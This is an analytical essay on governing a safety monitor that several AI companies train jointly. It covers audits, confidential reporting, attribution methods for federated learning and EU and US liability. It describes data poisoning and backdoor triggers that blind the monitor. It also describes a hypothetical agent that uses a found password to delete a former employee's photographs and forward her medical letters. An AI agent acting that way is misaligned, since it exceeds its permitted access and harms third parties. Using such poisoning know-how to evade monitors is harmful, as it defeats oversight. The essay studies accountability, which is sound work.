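How an organization defines harm affects which incidents it records. For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) checked whether hospitals had recorded the harm that its own reviewers found in patients' records. Hospitals had missed half of these events, often because they defined harm narrowly. An earlier review, published in 2012, found that they missed 86%, according to TechTarget. The later figure is a clear improvement, but the comparison doesn't show whether better definitions caused it.

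The California results suggest that common rules still leave plenty of room for error. Hospitals may also fail to report what they have recorded. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals were required to report 15 of the 94 recorded events to outside authorities but reported only five. Fifteen cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that hospitals don't always report events when required to. Common definitions would help a shared monitor mainly by giving outsiders a standard for checking each company's labels.

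### Relabelling by outsiders

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children has had outsiders check its list of hashes of child abuse material. Concentrix (2024), a content moderation company, reviewed all 538,922 items against the US legal definition, with two independent reviews of each. The reviewers confirmed 99.99% and found 59 exceptions, which the Center removed within five business days.

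The check was thorough, but it covered only items already on the list, so it couldn't reveal any that the Center had wrongly left off. Reviewers who checked only the "harmful" labels in the companies' pool would likewise miss C's 500 cases. If they also checked 100 random cases that C had labelled harmless, they would have about a 92% chance of seeing at least one of the 500. If C had withheld the 500 cases instead, no sample from the pool would include them.

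Relabelling AI incidents would also take more work. Concentrix used nine moderators for about eight weeks, or roughly 3,000 reviews per person per working day. Nobody could properly read 3,000 long agent logs in a day, and judging whether an agent had permission may require information that only C holds. Outsiders could concentrate on cases where companies disagree, plus a random sample of the rest.

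### Random audits

An auditor has to look at a company's own records to find withheld cases. The best evidence that such audits can work comes from an experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories there normally hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The researchers randomly divided 473 factories between this system and a new one with four changes.

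1. The experiment assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the work.
3. An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the usual system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. The new system cut these false reports by 80%, and factories polluted less. The researchers introduced the changes together, so they couldn't tell how much each one contributed.

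Gujarat already certified its auditors and could withdraw certification for inaccurate reports, but this hadn't kept them honest. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would also certify auditors, so it matters who would choose and pay them and whether anyone would check their work. If C could pick its own auditor, the auditor would have a reason to overlook the 500 cases.

Argentina's experience is less encouraging. Banks there appear to have manipulated their loan ratings even though the central bank audited a random sample of each bank's loans every month. Giannetti and colleagues suggest that the changes were hard to detect because banks raised some ratings and lowered others, so ratings weren't systematically inflated or deflated. An inspector can measure a factory's emissions again, but can't easily prove that a banker should have given a loan a rating of 1 instead of 2. Safety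 labels are harder to check than emissions but easier than loan ratings. An auditor can verify that C's agent used a stolen password, but needs a written definition to show that "harmless" is the wrong label.

### Reporting duties and legal shelter

Audits could also make companies more reluctant to join a shared monitor if the findings went straight to regulators. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that companies "will rationally limit what they share" if sharing triggers a duty to report. It recommends voluntary channels for near misses and less serious events. The Forum's members have an interest in lighter reporting duties, but the warning is plausible because a company can avoid paperwork and attention by staying silent.

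Lawmakers could reduce the problem by making the incident itself trigger the duty to report. If C has to report a break-in to a regulator whether or not it tells the operator, it gains much less by hiding the case from the operator.

Companies may also want a guarantee that courts can't use their reports against them. Experience with cyberattacks suggests that such protection can hide failures. US law often keeps communications with lawyers, and work consultants do for those lawyers, out of lawsuits. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others about how companies respond to attacks. Lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements and limited who inside the company could see the findings. They increasingly told investigators not to write a final report, and often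 refused to give insurers, regulators or the police any written documents.

The company itself may then learn less from the attack. Interviews can't establish how common each practice is, but the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020. Schwarcz and colleagues propose making the investigation confidential whether or not a lawyer runs it, while requiring companies to disclose specific evidence and analysis about the attack. Under a similar rule, C could keep its engineers' candid discussion of a break-in confidential, but it would have to disclose when the break-in happened and what the agent did. It also couldn't make its original logs confidential by sending copies to the operator.

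Legal protection doesn't guarantee that organisations will share safety data. In 2005 the US Congress created a programme that lets hospitals share such data in confidence with specialist organisations. HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) found that the programme had helped some hospitals but had fallen short nationally. Some hospitals were still unsure what the law protected, and definitions of harm varied too much for anyone to combine the data easily.

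### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation has had more success in getting people to report. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, started its own reporting programme in 1975 and had received no reports after six months. The pilots' union argued that the regulator shouldn't receive the reports, and NASA took over as a neutral party. The FAA pays for the system and gives people who report limited immunity from penalties. NASA (2017) counted 91,970 reports in 2016 and more than 1.48 million since the system began, and had issued over 6,350 safety alerts based on them.

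These numbers show that people are willing to report, but not what share of incidents they report or how many accidents the alerts prevented. The neutral recipient and the promise of immunity were introduced at about the same time, so the history can't show which mattered more.

Confidentiality would be harder to maintain among AI companies than among pilots, because there are many thousands of pilots. With only five companies, the details of an incident could easily reveal whose agent was involved. The part of the aviation system most worth copying may be that individuals can report without going through their employer. An engineer at C who had seen agents using stolen passwords could tell a neutral body, even if C's managers had decided to label the cases harmless. The report wouldn't supply 500 training examples, but auditors would know what to look for in C's records.

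## Tracing a failure to the company that caused it

Suppose an agent at company B finds a password in an email and uses it to copy a customer's private records, and the shared monitor doesn't flag it. The customer and the five companies will want to know who is to blame. Software can help find which company's data or updates caused the failure, but it can't determine whether that company did anything wrong.

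### Four questions for an investigation

1. Which inputs fail? Investigators can rerun the agent's log through the version of the monitor that B was using. If it scores 0.85 and B had set its threshold at 0.9, B's threshold was the problem. If it scores 0.2, the monitor was wrong, and they can vary the log to see which similar cases it also misses.
2. Which part of training produced the failure? They can run the same cases through earlier versions. If version 11 catches 90% of them and version 12 catches 30%, something changed in the training between the two.
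3. Whose contribution was it? The answer could be one company, several companies together, or the operator, if it combined the contributions wrongly.
4. Why did the company contribute it? It may have been malicious or careless, or merely unlucky, for example if an outsider planted text in its records.

### Retraining without one company

The most direct way to test whether a company caused a failure is to retrain the monitor without that company's data and see whether the failure disappears. The operator can do this alone if the companies pooled their data. With federated learning, the remaining companies have to repeat their training on the same data as before, and the operator can't see whether they have changed it.

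This test can mislead when two companies make the same mistake. Suppose C and D both label password theft as harmless, while E labels it correctly. The operator trains monitors on data from A and B plus different combinations of C, D and E, with these invented results.

| Companies added to A and B | Miss rate on password theft |
|---|---|
| None, or E only | 10% |
| C only, or D only | 70% |
| C and E, or D and E | 64% |
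| C and D | 76% |
| C, D and E | 70% |

Removing C or D alone from the full group lowers the miss rate by only 6 points. Each company could therefore claim that it had little effect, although together they raised the miss rate by 60 points.

### Shapley values for three companies

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, deals with this overlap. It adds the companies one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each one makes. For company $i$ among $n$ companies,

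$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\left[v(P_i \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i)\right]$$

where $P_i$ is the group of companies that joined before $i$, and $v$ is the miss rate of a monitor trained with that group. Three companies can join in six orders.

| Order of joining | Change from C | Change from D | Change from E |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, D, E | +60 | +6 | −6 |
| C, E, D | +60 | +6 | −6 |
| D, C, E | +6 | +60 | −6 |
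| D, E, C | +6 | +60 | −6 |
| E, C, D | +54 | +6 | 0 |
| E, D, C | +6 | +54 | 0 |
| **Average** | **+32** | **+32** | **−4** |

C and D are each responsible for 32 points, and E's correct labels reduce the increase by 4. The three values add up to the full 60 points.

The operator needs a monitor for every possible group of companies, so the cost grows quickly, from 8 monitors for three companies to 32 for five and 1,024 for ten. Five companies could probably afford this for a small monitor after a serious incident. Confidentiality is also a problem, because a monitor trained with only one company added reveals a lot about that company's data. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) cites Zheng, Cao and Yoshikawa's secure version of the calculation for organisations that train together.

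### Tracing from saved updates

Other methods avoid retraining by using updates that the operator saved. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, calculate how far each participant's updates pushed the model towards the wrong answer:

$$s_i = -\sum_t \alpha_t\, \nabla \ell(x, y; w_t)\cdot g_t^{i}$$

$x$ is the input the model got wrong, $y$ is the wrong answer, and $\ell$ is the error the model would have if $y$ were correct. The update from participant $i$ in round $t$ is $g_t^i$, and $\alpha_t$ is the step size. A high score means the participant's updates made the wrong answer more likely.

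An honest participant can also have a high score. If D has many chemistry conversations that really are harmless, its updates push the monitor towards answering "harmless" in general. Jia and colleagues therefore calculate a second score using a random input with the same answer. D would score high on both, while a saboteur who targeted password theft would score high mainly on the first score. Their method then groups participants with similar scores.

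Five companies may be too few for clustering. In *FedAttr*, Zhang, Guo and Huang (2026) tested the method on ten participants, three of which had trained on marked documents, and it identified none of the three. A version with simpler clustering identified between 33% and 100% of them, but wrongly flagged about a fifth of the innocent participants. The test was somewhat unfair, because Jia's team had designed the method to catch deliberate attacks.

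### Following neurons back to participants

*TraceFL* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023) traces a single decision through the model's neurons, the units that each compute a weighted sum of their inputs.

1. The operator runs the failed input through the shared model and measures how much each neuron affected the answer.
2. It splits each neuron's sum into one share per participant. This is possible because the shared parameters are a weighted average of the participants' own.
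3. It multiplies each share by the neuron's importance and adds up each participant's total. The participant with the highest total ranks first.

The method always ranks some company first, even if none did anything wrong. In the earlier example of federated averaging, when E honestly sent 0.80, A supplied the largest share of the shared parameter, 0.24 of 0.56, mainly because it had the most data. When E sent 10 instead, E supplied 0.50 of 1.02, while A still supplied 0.24. If that parameter decided the answer, the method would rank A first in the honest case and E first in the other.

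*Towards Node Liability in Federated Learning* (Malandrino and Chiasserini, 2021) describes a method in which the server records how far each participant's update is from the average in every layer of the network. After a wrong decision, the server identifies the layers that mattered most and gives more weight to the distances in those layers. It flags any participant whose weighted distance is more than twice the average.

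*ProToken* (Gill, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) extends neuron tracing to text written by language models. It scores each participant for every token (a word or part of a word) and adds up the scores. It examines only the later layers to save computation.

| Method | Test | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceFL, by Gill and colleagues | Ten participants, one with a falsified label; images and text | Named the faulty participant 99% of the time | 3.7 seconds per trace |
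| Node liability, by Malandrino and Chiasserini | Ten participants, one labelling every handwritten "x" as "9" | The faulty participant stood out in every round | 18% more time per decision; 7.2 kB of records per participant per round |
| ProToken, by Gill and colleagues | Six participants, two trained to refuse after a trigger; models of up to 1 billion parameters | Named one of the two 98.6% of the time | 1.1 to 1.9 seconds per trace |

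ProToken's task was easier than it sounds. Naming either of the two participants with the trigger counted as correct, so a random guess would have been right a third of the time. In a larger test, 25 of 55 participants had the trigger, and the method was right more than 92% of the time, compared with 45% for guessing. The researchers also used only answers in which the trigger had worked, so they always knew that a participant was responsible.

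TraceFL's result may not carry over to a monitor. Its datasets had nine to 14 categories, spread unevenly among the participants. For correct predictions, the researchers counted a participant as responsible if its data included the predicted category. A monitor may have only two categories, harmful and harmless, and all five companies have examples of both, so this rule would count all five as responsible for every correct prediction.

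The node liability experiment more closely resembles selective labelling. The model's overall accuracy barely changed, but its accuracy on the character "x" was noticeably lower until the researchers removed the faulty participant. Each participant had one character that was ten times as common as the others, so the method worked despite some differences in data. The researchers didn't test an honest participant whose data included something that no other participant had.

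### Finding the examples responsible

When companies pool their training data, investigators can look for the individual training examples behind a failure, as well as the companies. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods for finding such examples, using seven language models and five tasks. Some methods estimate how training on an example changes the model's error. Others search for examples that resemble the output, based on the model's internal activity, a separate model's summary of the text, or shared words.

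Methods of the same type agreed moderately well on how to rank the training examples. Methods of different types agreed much less, and their agreement varied by task. The researchers compared the methods only with each other, not with the true causes, so the results don't show which method to trust.

If one method traced a failure to C's examples and another traced it to D's, each company would cite the result that favored it. The companies should therefore choose a method before anything goes wrong, and test it by planting known errors in a trial monitor.

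### What secure aggregation hides

TraceFL, ProToken, node liability and Jia's method all require the operator to see each participant's update or model. Secure aggregation prevents this. Suppose A, B and C have updates of 1, 2 and 6 for one parameter. Each pair of companies secretly agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If A and B choose 50, A and C choose 20, and B and C choose 70, they send:

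- A: 1 + 50 + 20 = 71
- B: 2 − 50 + 70 = 22
- C: 6 − 20 − 70 = −84

The random numbers cancel out when the operator adds up what it receives, leaving the correct sum of 9. But the operator can't tell that C's update was 6.

The operator could work out company C's update by subtracting the sum of the other companies' updates from the sum of all of them. That would make tracing easy but defeat the purpose of secure aggregation, which is to hide each company's update. Zhang and colleagues propose a compromise in which the operator collects sums from several random groups that include C and several that don't, then subtracts the second average from the first. The other companies' updates mostly cancel out, leaving a rough estimate of C's. The operator refuses any combination of groups that would make the estimate too exact.

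In a test of a tracing method, ten participants jointly trained a language model with 3 billion parameters. Three of them used documents containing a watermark, a hidden pattern that training passes on to the model. The method identified all three, flagged no one else, and added 6.3% to the training time.

A simpler test, which looked for the watermark in each participant's update, wrongly accused 57% of the innocent participants in one setting. The shared model had already picked up the watermark, so everyone who trained it further seemed guilty. Zhang's team avoided this by measuring how much each update strengthened the watermark. Investigators of a shared monitor would have to do something similar, because honest companies also start each round from a monitor that may already contain the fault.

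The method looks less promising for five rival AI companies. When the participants' data differed sharply, it identified only 67% of those who had used the watermarked documents, and when the data differed even more, it wrongly flagged 11% of those who had not. It also assumes everyone follows the rules, which a saboteur might not do. The privacy protection weakens as the groups get smaller, and with five companies each group could include at most three companies besides the one under investigation.

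The researchers also knew what pattern to look for, whereas the companies may not discover a failure until months after training. The operator could save its estimates and later test how much each one raised the miss rate on the failed cases, but nobody has shown that this works.

### The double black box

*Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues, 2025) argues that federated learning makes accountability harder in hospitals. Doctors often can't tell why an AI system reached its conclusion, which is one black box. Federated learning adds a second, because neither the developers nor any single hospital can examine all the data used to train the system.

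If one hospital contributes poor data to a system trained by federated learning, and the system then leads doctors to mistreat patients, the developers may be unable to identify the hospital, hold it responsible or deter others from doing the same. They may have to withdraw the system from every hospital and redesign it. Hatherley and colleagues think this problem is built into federated learning, because the method is supposed to stop people from learning about the training data, and tracing an error to its source requires that knowledge.

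The operator never receives individual training examples, so it cannot trace a failure to one of them. It may still be able to identify the company responsible, since TraceFL and the node liability method identified contributors without access to anyone's data. But both methods required access to individual updates or models. Secure aggregation hides these, so there is much more reason to doubt that the operator can identify the contributor when the companies use it.

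### Records to open after an incident

The companies could keep their updates secret during normal operation and let investigators see them after a serious failure. Each company would encrypt its updates and store them with the operator. The companies could split the key among the operator, an outside auditor and a court, so that no one of those three could open the records alone. If the monitor has 1 billion parameters and each takes two bytes, an update is 2 GB. Five companies training for 100 rounds would produce about 1,000 GB, which is cheap to store.

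Investigators also need to know that nobody has changed the evidence. Before training, C can compute a hash of its dataset and give it to the operator. This hash is a cryptographic commitment, because C can't later produce a different dataset with the same hash. After an incident, C gives the dataset to an auditor, who hashes it again and checks that the two hashes match. C has to keep the data for this check, so a rule requiring it to delete conversations after 30 days would also make it delete the evidence.

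In *Towards an Accountable and Reproducible Federated Learning*, Baracaldo, Anwar and colleagues (2022) combine records of the training process into a fact sheet for auditors. Each participant signs a statement of what data it used, how it prepared the data and what it sent in each round. The operator signs statements about what it received and how it combined the updates. A shared, tamper-evident ledger stores the statements, and software checks whether they agree. The researchers built a prototype for German cities that were training a model to sort citizens' suggestions. The prototype also saves the exchanged models in encrypted storage so that an auditor can reconstruct the process.

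A fact sheet can show that the operator left out D's update or used the wrong settings but, like any signed record, it can't show that C labelled its data falsely. Baracaldo and colleagues also don't settle how to balance transparency against privacy.

Companies can check the operator's work without giving up secure aggregation. *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for participants to verify that the operator combined the updates correctly while keeping each update secret. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) adds commitments and signed evidence of which participants the server included. These checks matter because an operator that made a mistake would have a reason to blame a contributor.

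*VeilFL* (2026) allows a participant to be identified only after a public log has recorded a set number of failed checks by that participant. The system runs a limited automatic check on each hidden update and links the failures that come from the same participant. This could deter repeated cheating, but it would be little use after one disastrous incident. An update that passes the check also never counts as a failure, whatever harm it does.

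### Cases that no company contributed

None of these methods can find data that a company withheld. If C withholds its 500 cases of password theft, as in the earlier example, the monitor may miss a password theft at B because it has seen too few examples. C's updates contain nothing about password theft, so retraining without them makes no difference, and C appears innocent.

Sealed records don't solve this, because if C hashes its list of incidents every month, it can't remove one later but can still leave one off from the start. To find omitted incidents, auditors would have to search C's own records. If they found the 500 cases, the operator could train a new version that included them. If the miss rate on password theft then fell from 40% to 10%, the missing cases would account for 30 percentage points of the original miss rate.

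Free-riding is a little easier to detect, because the operator can see when a company has sent few examples or, in federated learning, declared few. But a company that has little effect on the monitor isn't necessarily free-riding. If retraining without E changes almost nothing, E may have contributed junk, or it may have honestly contributed the same kinds of example as its rivals. Auditors would again have to examine E's own records to tell which.

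### Causing a failure without being at fault

A company can help cause a failure without doing anything wrong. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, adding clean images made a backdoor much more effective. If E planted a similar backdoor in the monitor and A supplied clean data, retraining without A's data would weaken the backdoor. Shapley values would then assign A part of the responsibility, although only E had cheated.

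A company might send poisoned updates that have no effect because robust aggregation removes them. The company would have caused no failure, but the others would still have good reason to expel it.

Even when investigators find the right company, its errors may not show whether it acted deliberately. Malandrino and Chiasserini point out that a participant that labels every "x" as "9" could be a sophisticated attacker or an honest organisation with faulty equipment. C's false labels on password theft could likewise be deliberate or accidental.

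Investigators therefore need evidence from C showing who changed the labels, when, and whether anyone warned them. How much evidence is enough depends on the legal standard of proof. Investigators should also test any private version of the monitor that C uses. If that version catches password theft that the shared monitor misses, they would have good reason to suspect sabotage, because a saboteur would want to protect its own systems.

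## Who is answerable when a shared monitor fails

Tracing a failure to a company doesn't settle who has to answer for it. Several organisations may have contributed, some by doing nothing, and the person harmed may have no contract with any of them. In the EU, that person can often claim from the company whose AI system did the damage. It is much less clear what the monitor's operator owes, or what a participating company owes if it hid its incidents.

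### One failure, four organisations

Suppose a small firm uses company A's agent to free up storage space. The agent finds a former employee's old password and uses it to log in to her personal online storage. It deletes her family photographs and forwards her medical letters to the firm. Recovering the photographs costs her €8,000. She has never been A's customer. The shared monitor scored the agent's actions at 0.2, far below A's threshold of 0.8, so nobody intervened.

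An investigation finds that four organisations played a part.

- Company C had withheld 500 cases of its own agents using passwords they found, although it had promised the other members that it would submit every incident.
- The operator had told members that it tested the monitor for unauthorised access. Its test set contained no password theft, even though other companies had sent in 20 cases.
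- A had switched off its own monitor a year earlier to save money, while telling customers that it checked its agents' actions at all times.
- An outside auditor had checked the labels on 100 of C's submitted cases and found them correct. It then certified C's submissions as "complete" without looking at C's own records.

As in the earlier example, retraining the monitor with C's 500 cases cuts its miss rate on password theft from 40% to 10%. If the new version catches everything the old one did, C's cases would have prevented 30 of every 40 misses, so there is about a 75% chance that they would have prevented this one.

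### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson called this kind of situation "the problem of many hands". When many officials contribute to a government decision, it is hard to find anyone who is responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to ask what each person contributed, what they knew and whether they could have acted differently. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, which can be unfair because that person may not have known what was happening, and blaming the whole organisation, which lets the individuals off.

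In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing and added three more obstacles to accountability. People treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while refusing liability for it. In 2022 she, A. Feder Cooper, Emanuel Moss and Benjamin Laufer argued that machine learning makes all four obstacles worse, because developers build on other people's data and models and can dismiss a harmful mistake as part of a normal error rate. A could do that here by pointing out that every monitor misses something, but this miss came from a gap that C created and the operator could have found.

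People use "answerable" to mean three different things. The first is a duty to explain, which falls on anyone with relevant information. Company E did nothing wrong, but it should still tell investigators what it sent. The second is moral blame, which is narrower because it depends on what an organisation knew and could control. The third is legal liability, a duty to pay that can fall even on a company that took every reasonable care.

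C deserves the most blame. It knew that agents were stealing passwords, only it could disclose its cases, and it broke a promise. The operator controlled the tests and knew that contributors had reasons to hide incidents, so it should have looked for gaps. A knew nothing about C's cases, but it had the most control over what happened that day. It chose the agent's permissions and the threshold, and it had removed its second layer of protection. The auditor had the least control, but it vouched for something it hadn't checked.

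The law may rank them quite differently. A is the easiest to sue, and C may owe the victim nothing.

### What she can claim under EU product law

The main EU law is the revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It covers products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. Member states have to put it into national law, and no court has yet applied it. Older products stay under a 1985 directive that doesn't mention software. Retraining an older monitor may turn it into a new product, depending on how much the retraining changes it.

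If A released its agent after that date, the Directive treats the software as a product and A as its manufacturer. The victim must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage, but she doesn't have to show that A was careless.

The Directive covers only some kinds of damage, including the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for work, so it covers her photographs. Her medical letters probably aren't covered, because the agent copied them without destroying them. Only natural persons can claim, so the firm couldn't have used the Directive if the agent had deleted its accounts instead. Much of the damage that agents could do to businesses therefore falls outside it.

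A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. If the product's purpose is to prevent damage, as a safety monitor's is, courts must take into account any failure to do so. Such a failure is one factor among several, so a single miss doesn't automatically make a monitor defective. A retrained version doesn't prove that the original was defective either, because a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists.

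The rules on evidence help her. Once she has made a plausible case, a court can order A to disclose relevant evidence, and if A refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or causal link if she shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. She doesn't need to trace the failure to C. A can try to rebut the presumptions, but it can't reduce what it owes her by showing that C's silence contributed.

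The operator may be liable too, as the maker of a defective component. It wouldn't be liable if A's own design had caused the problem, for example if the monitor had scored the theft at 0.7 and A had set its threshold too high. But the monitor scored it at 0.2, so the operator can't use that defence. The Directive only applies to products supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", and the operator might argue that a non-profit's monitor isn't. Supplying it free of charge wouldn't be enough to win that argument, and a court might well consider a service for five large companies commercial. If A and the operator are both liable, she can collect the full €8,000 from either.

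C is harder to hold liable, because the records it withheld are not a component of any product. If C had sent false labels, it could argue that the Directive's introduction excludes mere information from the definition of a product. A federated learning update looks more like software, since it changes the monitor's parameters directly. A company might therefore face more liability for sending updates than for sending raw data. No court has decided either point.

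C's secrecy might even give A a defence, though it would probably fail. A manufacturer can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the old directive, that only accessible knowledge counts, and C's hidden cases weren't accessible. But the operator already had 20 cases from other companies and could have tested for the problem.

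After paying, A can seek reimbursement from other companies that are liable under the Directive. C probably isn't, so to recover money from C, A would have to rely on the membership agreement or another area of national law. The members can divide the cost among themselves however they like, but no contract can limit what A owes the victim. Victims can usually bring claims up to ten years after a product's release, so a company that deletes its training records after a few months may be unable to defend itself or prove its case against another member.

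### The AI Act and data protection

The EU's AI Act wouldn't compensate her, because it doesn't give victims a right to damages. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules. Even if A buys its monitor from a supplier, it can't transfer its own duty to reduce risks.

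C's duty to report is less clear. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. Many of C's 500 cases may have been near misses. C could legally withhold those from the regulator, even though it had promised to give them to the operator.

The Act also requires companies that supply tools or components for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, to agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access they will give. If A's agent were part of such a system, this could require the operator to explain how it tested the monitor. A general storage-tidying agent probably wouldn't be part of one.

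For the medical letters, she would use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to compensation for unlawful use of their personal data, including for distress. Organisations that jointly decide why and how to use personal data are "joint controllers", and each can be liable for all the damage unless it proves that it was in no way responsible.

Companies A to E would probably be joint controllers when they train the monitor on users' conversations. The operator could also be a joint controller, even if it never sees a conversation. In 2024 the Court of Justice held that IAB Europe, an online advertising association, could be a joint controller with its members because it set binding rules for recording users' consent, even though it had no direct access to the data. Secure aggregation therefore wouldn't necessarily protect the operator from liability.

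But the court added that joint responsibility for one use of data doesn't automatically extend to later uses. If the shared monitor leaked a conversation from its training data, the victim might be able to claim from all five companies. In this case, A's agent took the letters while working for the firm, so her claim would be against the firm and perhaps A.

### Negligence in the United States

US liability law varies by state. The victim could try a product liability claim. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let one proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, but that was an early ruling, and courts haven't settled when AI software counts as a product. Her other main option is a negligence claim, in which she must show that a company owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and harmed her as a result.

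A couldn't defend itself just by showing that all its rivals relied on the same monitor. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry can be careless. A court could likewise find A careless if a second monitor would have cost little compared with the harm it would have prevented.

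Section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, applies to the operator. Under it, someone who carelessly provides a safety service for others can be liable to a third party, even if they work for free. The third party must show that the carelessness increased the risk, that the provider had taken over somebody else's duty, or that somebody relied on the service. A relied on the monitor when it switched off its own. However, the rule covers only physical harm to people or property, and courts disagree about whether deleted files count.

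US courts have also disagreed about the liability of organisations that set safety standards. In 1996 New Jersey's Supreme Court held that the American Association of Blood Banks owed a duty of care to a man who caught HIV from a transfusion, partly because blood banks relied on its standards. Three years later, a California appeals court held that the same association owed no such duty to another infected patient. An operator that told companies how to test their agents could likewise be liable in one state and not in another.

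The closest precedent for the auditor's liability is *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), in which a woman slipped while wearing shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of approval. A California appeals court let her sue the publisher, which had neither made nor sold the shoes, because buyers relied on its endorsement. The auditor's use of the word "complete" exposes it to a similar claim. But the victim never saw the certificate, so she would have to argue that the operator relied on it and that this reliance led to her loss.

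C's liability depends on whether it stayed silent or misled people. US law rarely requires a company to volunteer information that might protect strangers. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), school officials wrote glowing references for an administrator without mentioning complaints of sexual misconduct, and a student at his next school said he molested her. California's Supreme Court held that the officials could be liable for misleading half-truths, though they would have had no duty to speak if they had written no references.

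By the same reasoning, C would face less legal risk if it submitted no agent records than if it submitted some and described them as complete, so a cautious lawyer would have a reason to recommend submitting none. C's promise to report every incident might create a duty to outsiders, but no court appears to have ruled on such a promise between AI companies.

The Supreme Court was reluctant to blame bystanders in a 2023 case against Twitter, which the family of a man killed by Islamic State had accused of helping the group. Claims Journal (2023) quotes Justice Clarence Thomas's view that the claimants had portrayed the companies as bystanders "watching passively". The case suggests that failing to stop misuse is legally very different from helping with it, but it concerned a law against assisting terrorism, so it doesn't protect A from a negligence claim.

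If several organisations are at fault, the victim's compensation may depend on where she sues. Suppose a jury awards her $10,000 and assigns 50% of the fault to company A, 30% to company C and 20% to the operator, which is bankrupt. Some states would let her collect the whole sum from A, which could then pursue C for its share. Others would make each company pay only its own part, so she would lose the operator's $2,000.

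### The terrorism hash database

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit set up by technology companies in 2017, has long divided responsibility for a shared safety system. It runs this system, a database of hashes of terrorist and violent extremist images, videos and documents. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), the database held about 2.4 million hashes at the end of 2025, representing roughly 408,000 distinct items. GIFCT had 39 members; Anthropic had joined that year, and X, a founding member, had left.

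A member that finds a terrorist video computes its hash and adds it to the database if the video fits GIFCT's categories. When somebody uploads a matching video to another platform, that platform decides under its own rules what to do. GIFCT can also create hashes, but governments can't add them directly. GIFCT (2025) notes that it doesn't store the original material, so it can't simply look at the video to check whether a member's hash is justified.

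Users appeal to the platform that removed their material. Suppose a human rights group uploads footage of a war crime, and one platform adds the footage's hash to the shared database as propaganda. A second platform removes its copy, and the group appeals there and wins. The hash is still in the database, so a third platform may remove the footage too. *Human Rights Assessment* (2021), which GIFCT commissioned from the consultancy BSR, found that only the company that had added a hash could remove it. BSR recommended suspending any hash that enough members disputed.

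Members can record whether they agree with a hash, but by the end of 2025 only about 2% of the 2.4 million hashes (roughly 48,000) had any such feedback. Nearly all of it was favourable, which could mean that the hashes are accurate or that members rarely comment on doubtful ones. Some companies also delete the original material after a time to comply with privacy law, which leaves nothing to check a disputed hash against. Somebody must also be able to correct a company's entries after it leaves, as X did.

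Critics think this arrangement lets mistakes spread while nobody takes responsibility for them. In *The Rise of Content Cartels*, the legal scholar Douek (2020) called for more transparency and accountability when companies remove material across the industry. In a later presentation, Douek said that one of the database's problems was that it had no way to correct mistakes. The digital rights group EFF argues that a single wrong classification "echoes across social media platforms" and can erase evidence of war crimes.

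GIFCT replies that a match doesn't automatically remove anything. Rasmussen (2021), its director at the time, added in *HRIA Response Letter* that every company using the database must have an adequate appeals process. Both sides may be right, because the effect depends on what each platform does with a match. BSR found that large companies treated matches mainly as tips, while small ones relied on the database more heavily. Some people feared that small companies would remove matches without review, but others familiar with such companies told BSR that these companies often reviewed material by hand because they lacked automated tools. To find out how often mistakes spread, researchers would need to know how many removals follow a match and how many appeals succeed. BSR urged members to publish those figures.

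BSR later wrote that GIFCT's detailed reports had helped GIFCT gain outsiders' trust, but BSR has worked for GIFCT, so its opinion isn't independent. BSR's *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment* also warns of similar problems with Lantern, the child-safety programme: users may get no explanation when a shared signal leads a platform to act against them, and companies may be slow to delete a false signal.

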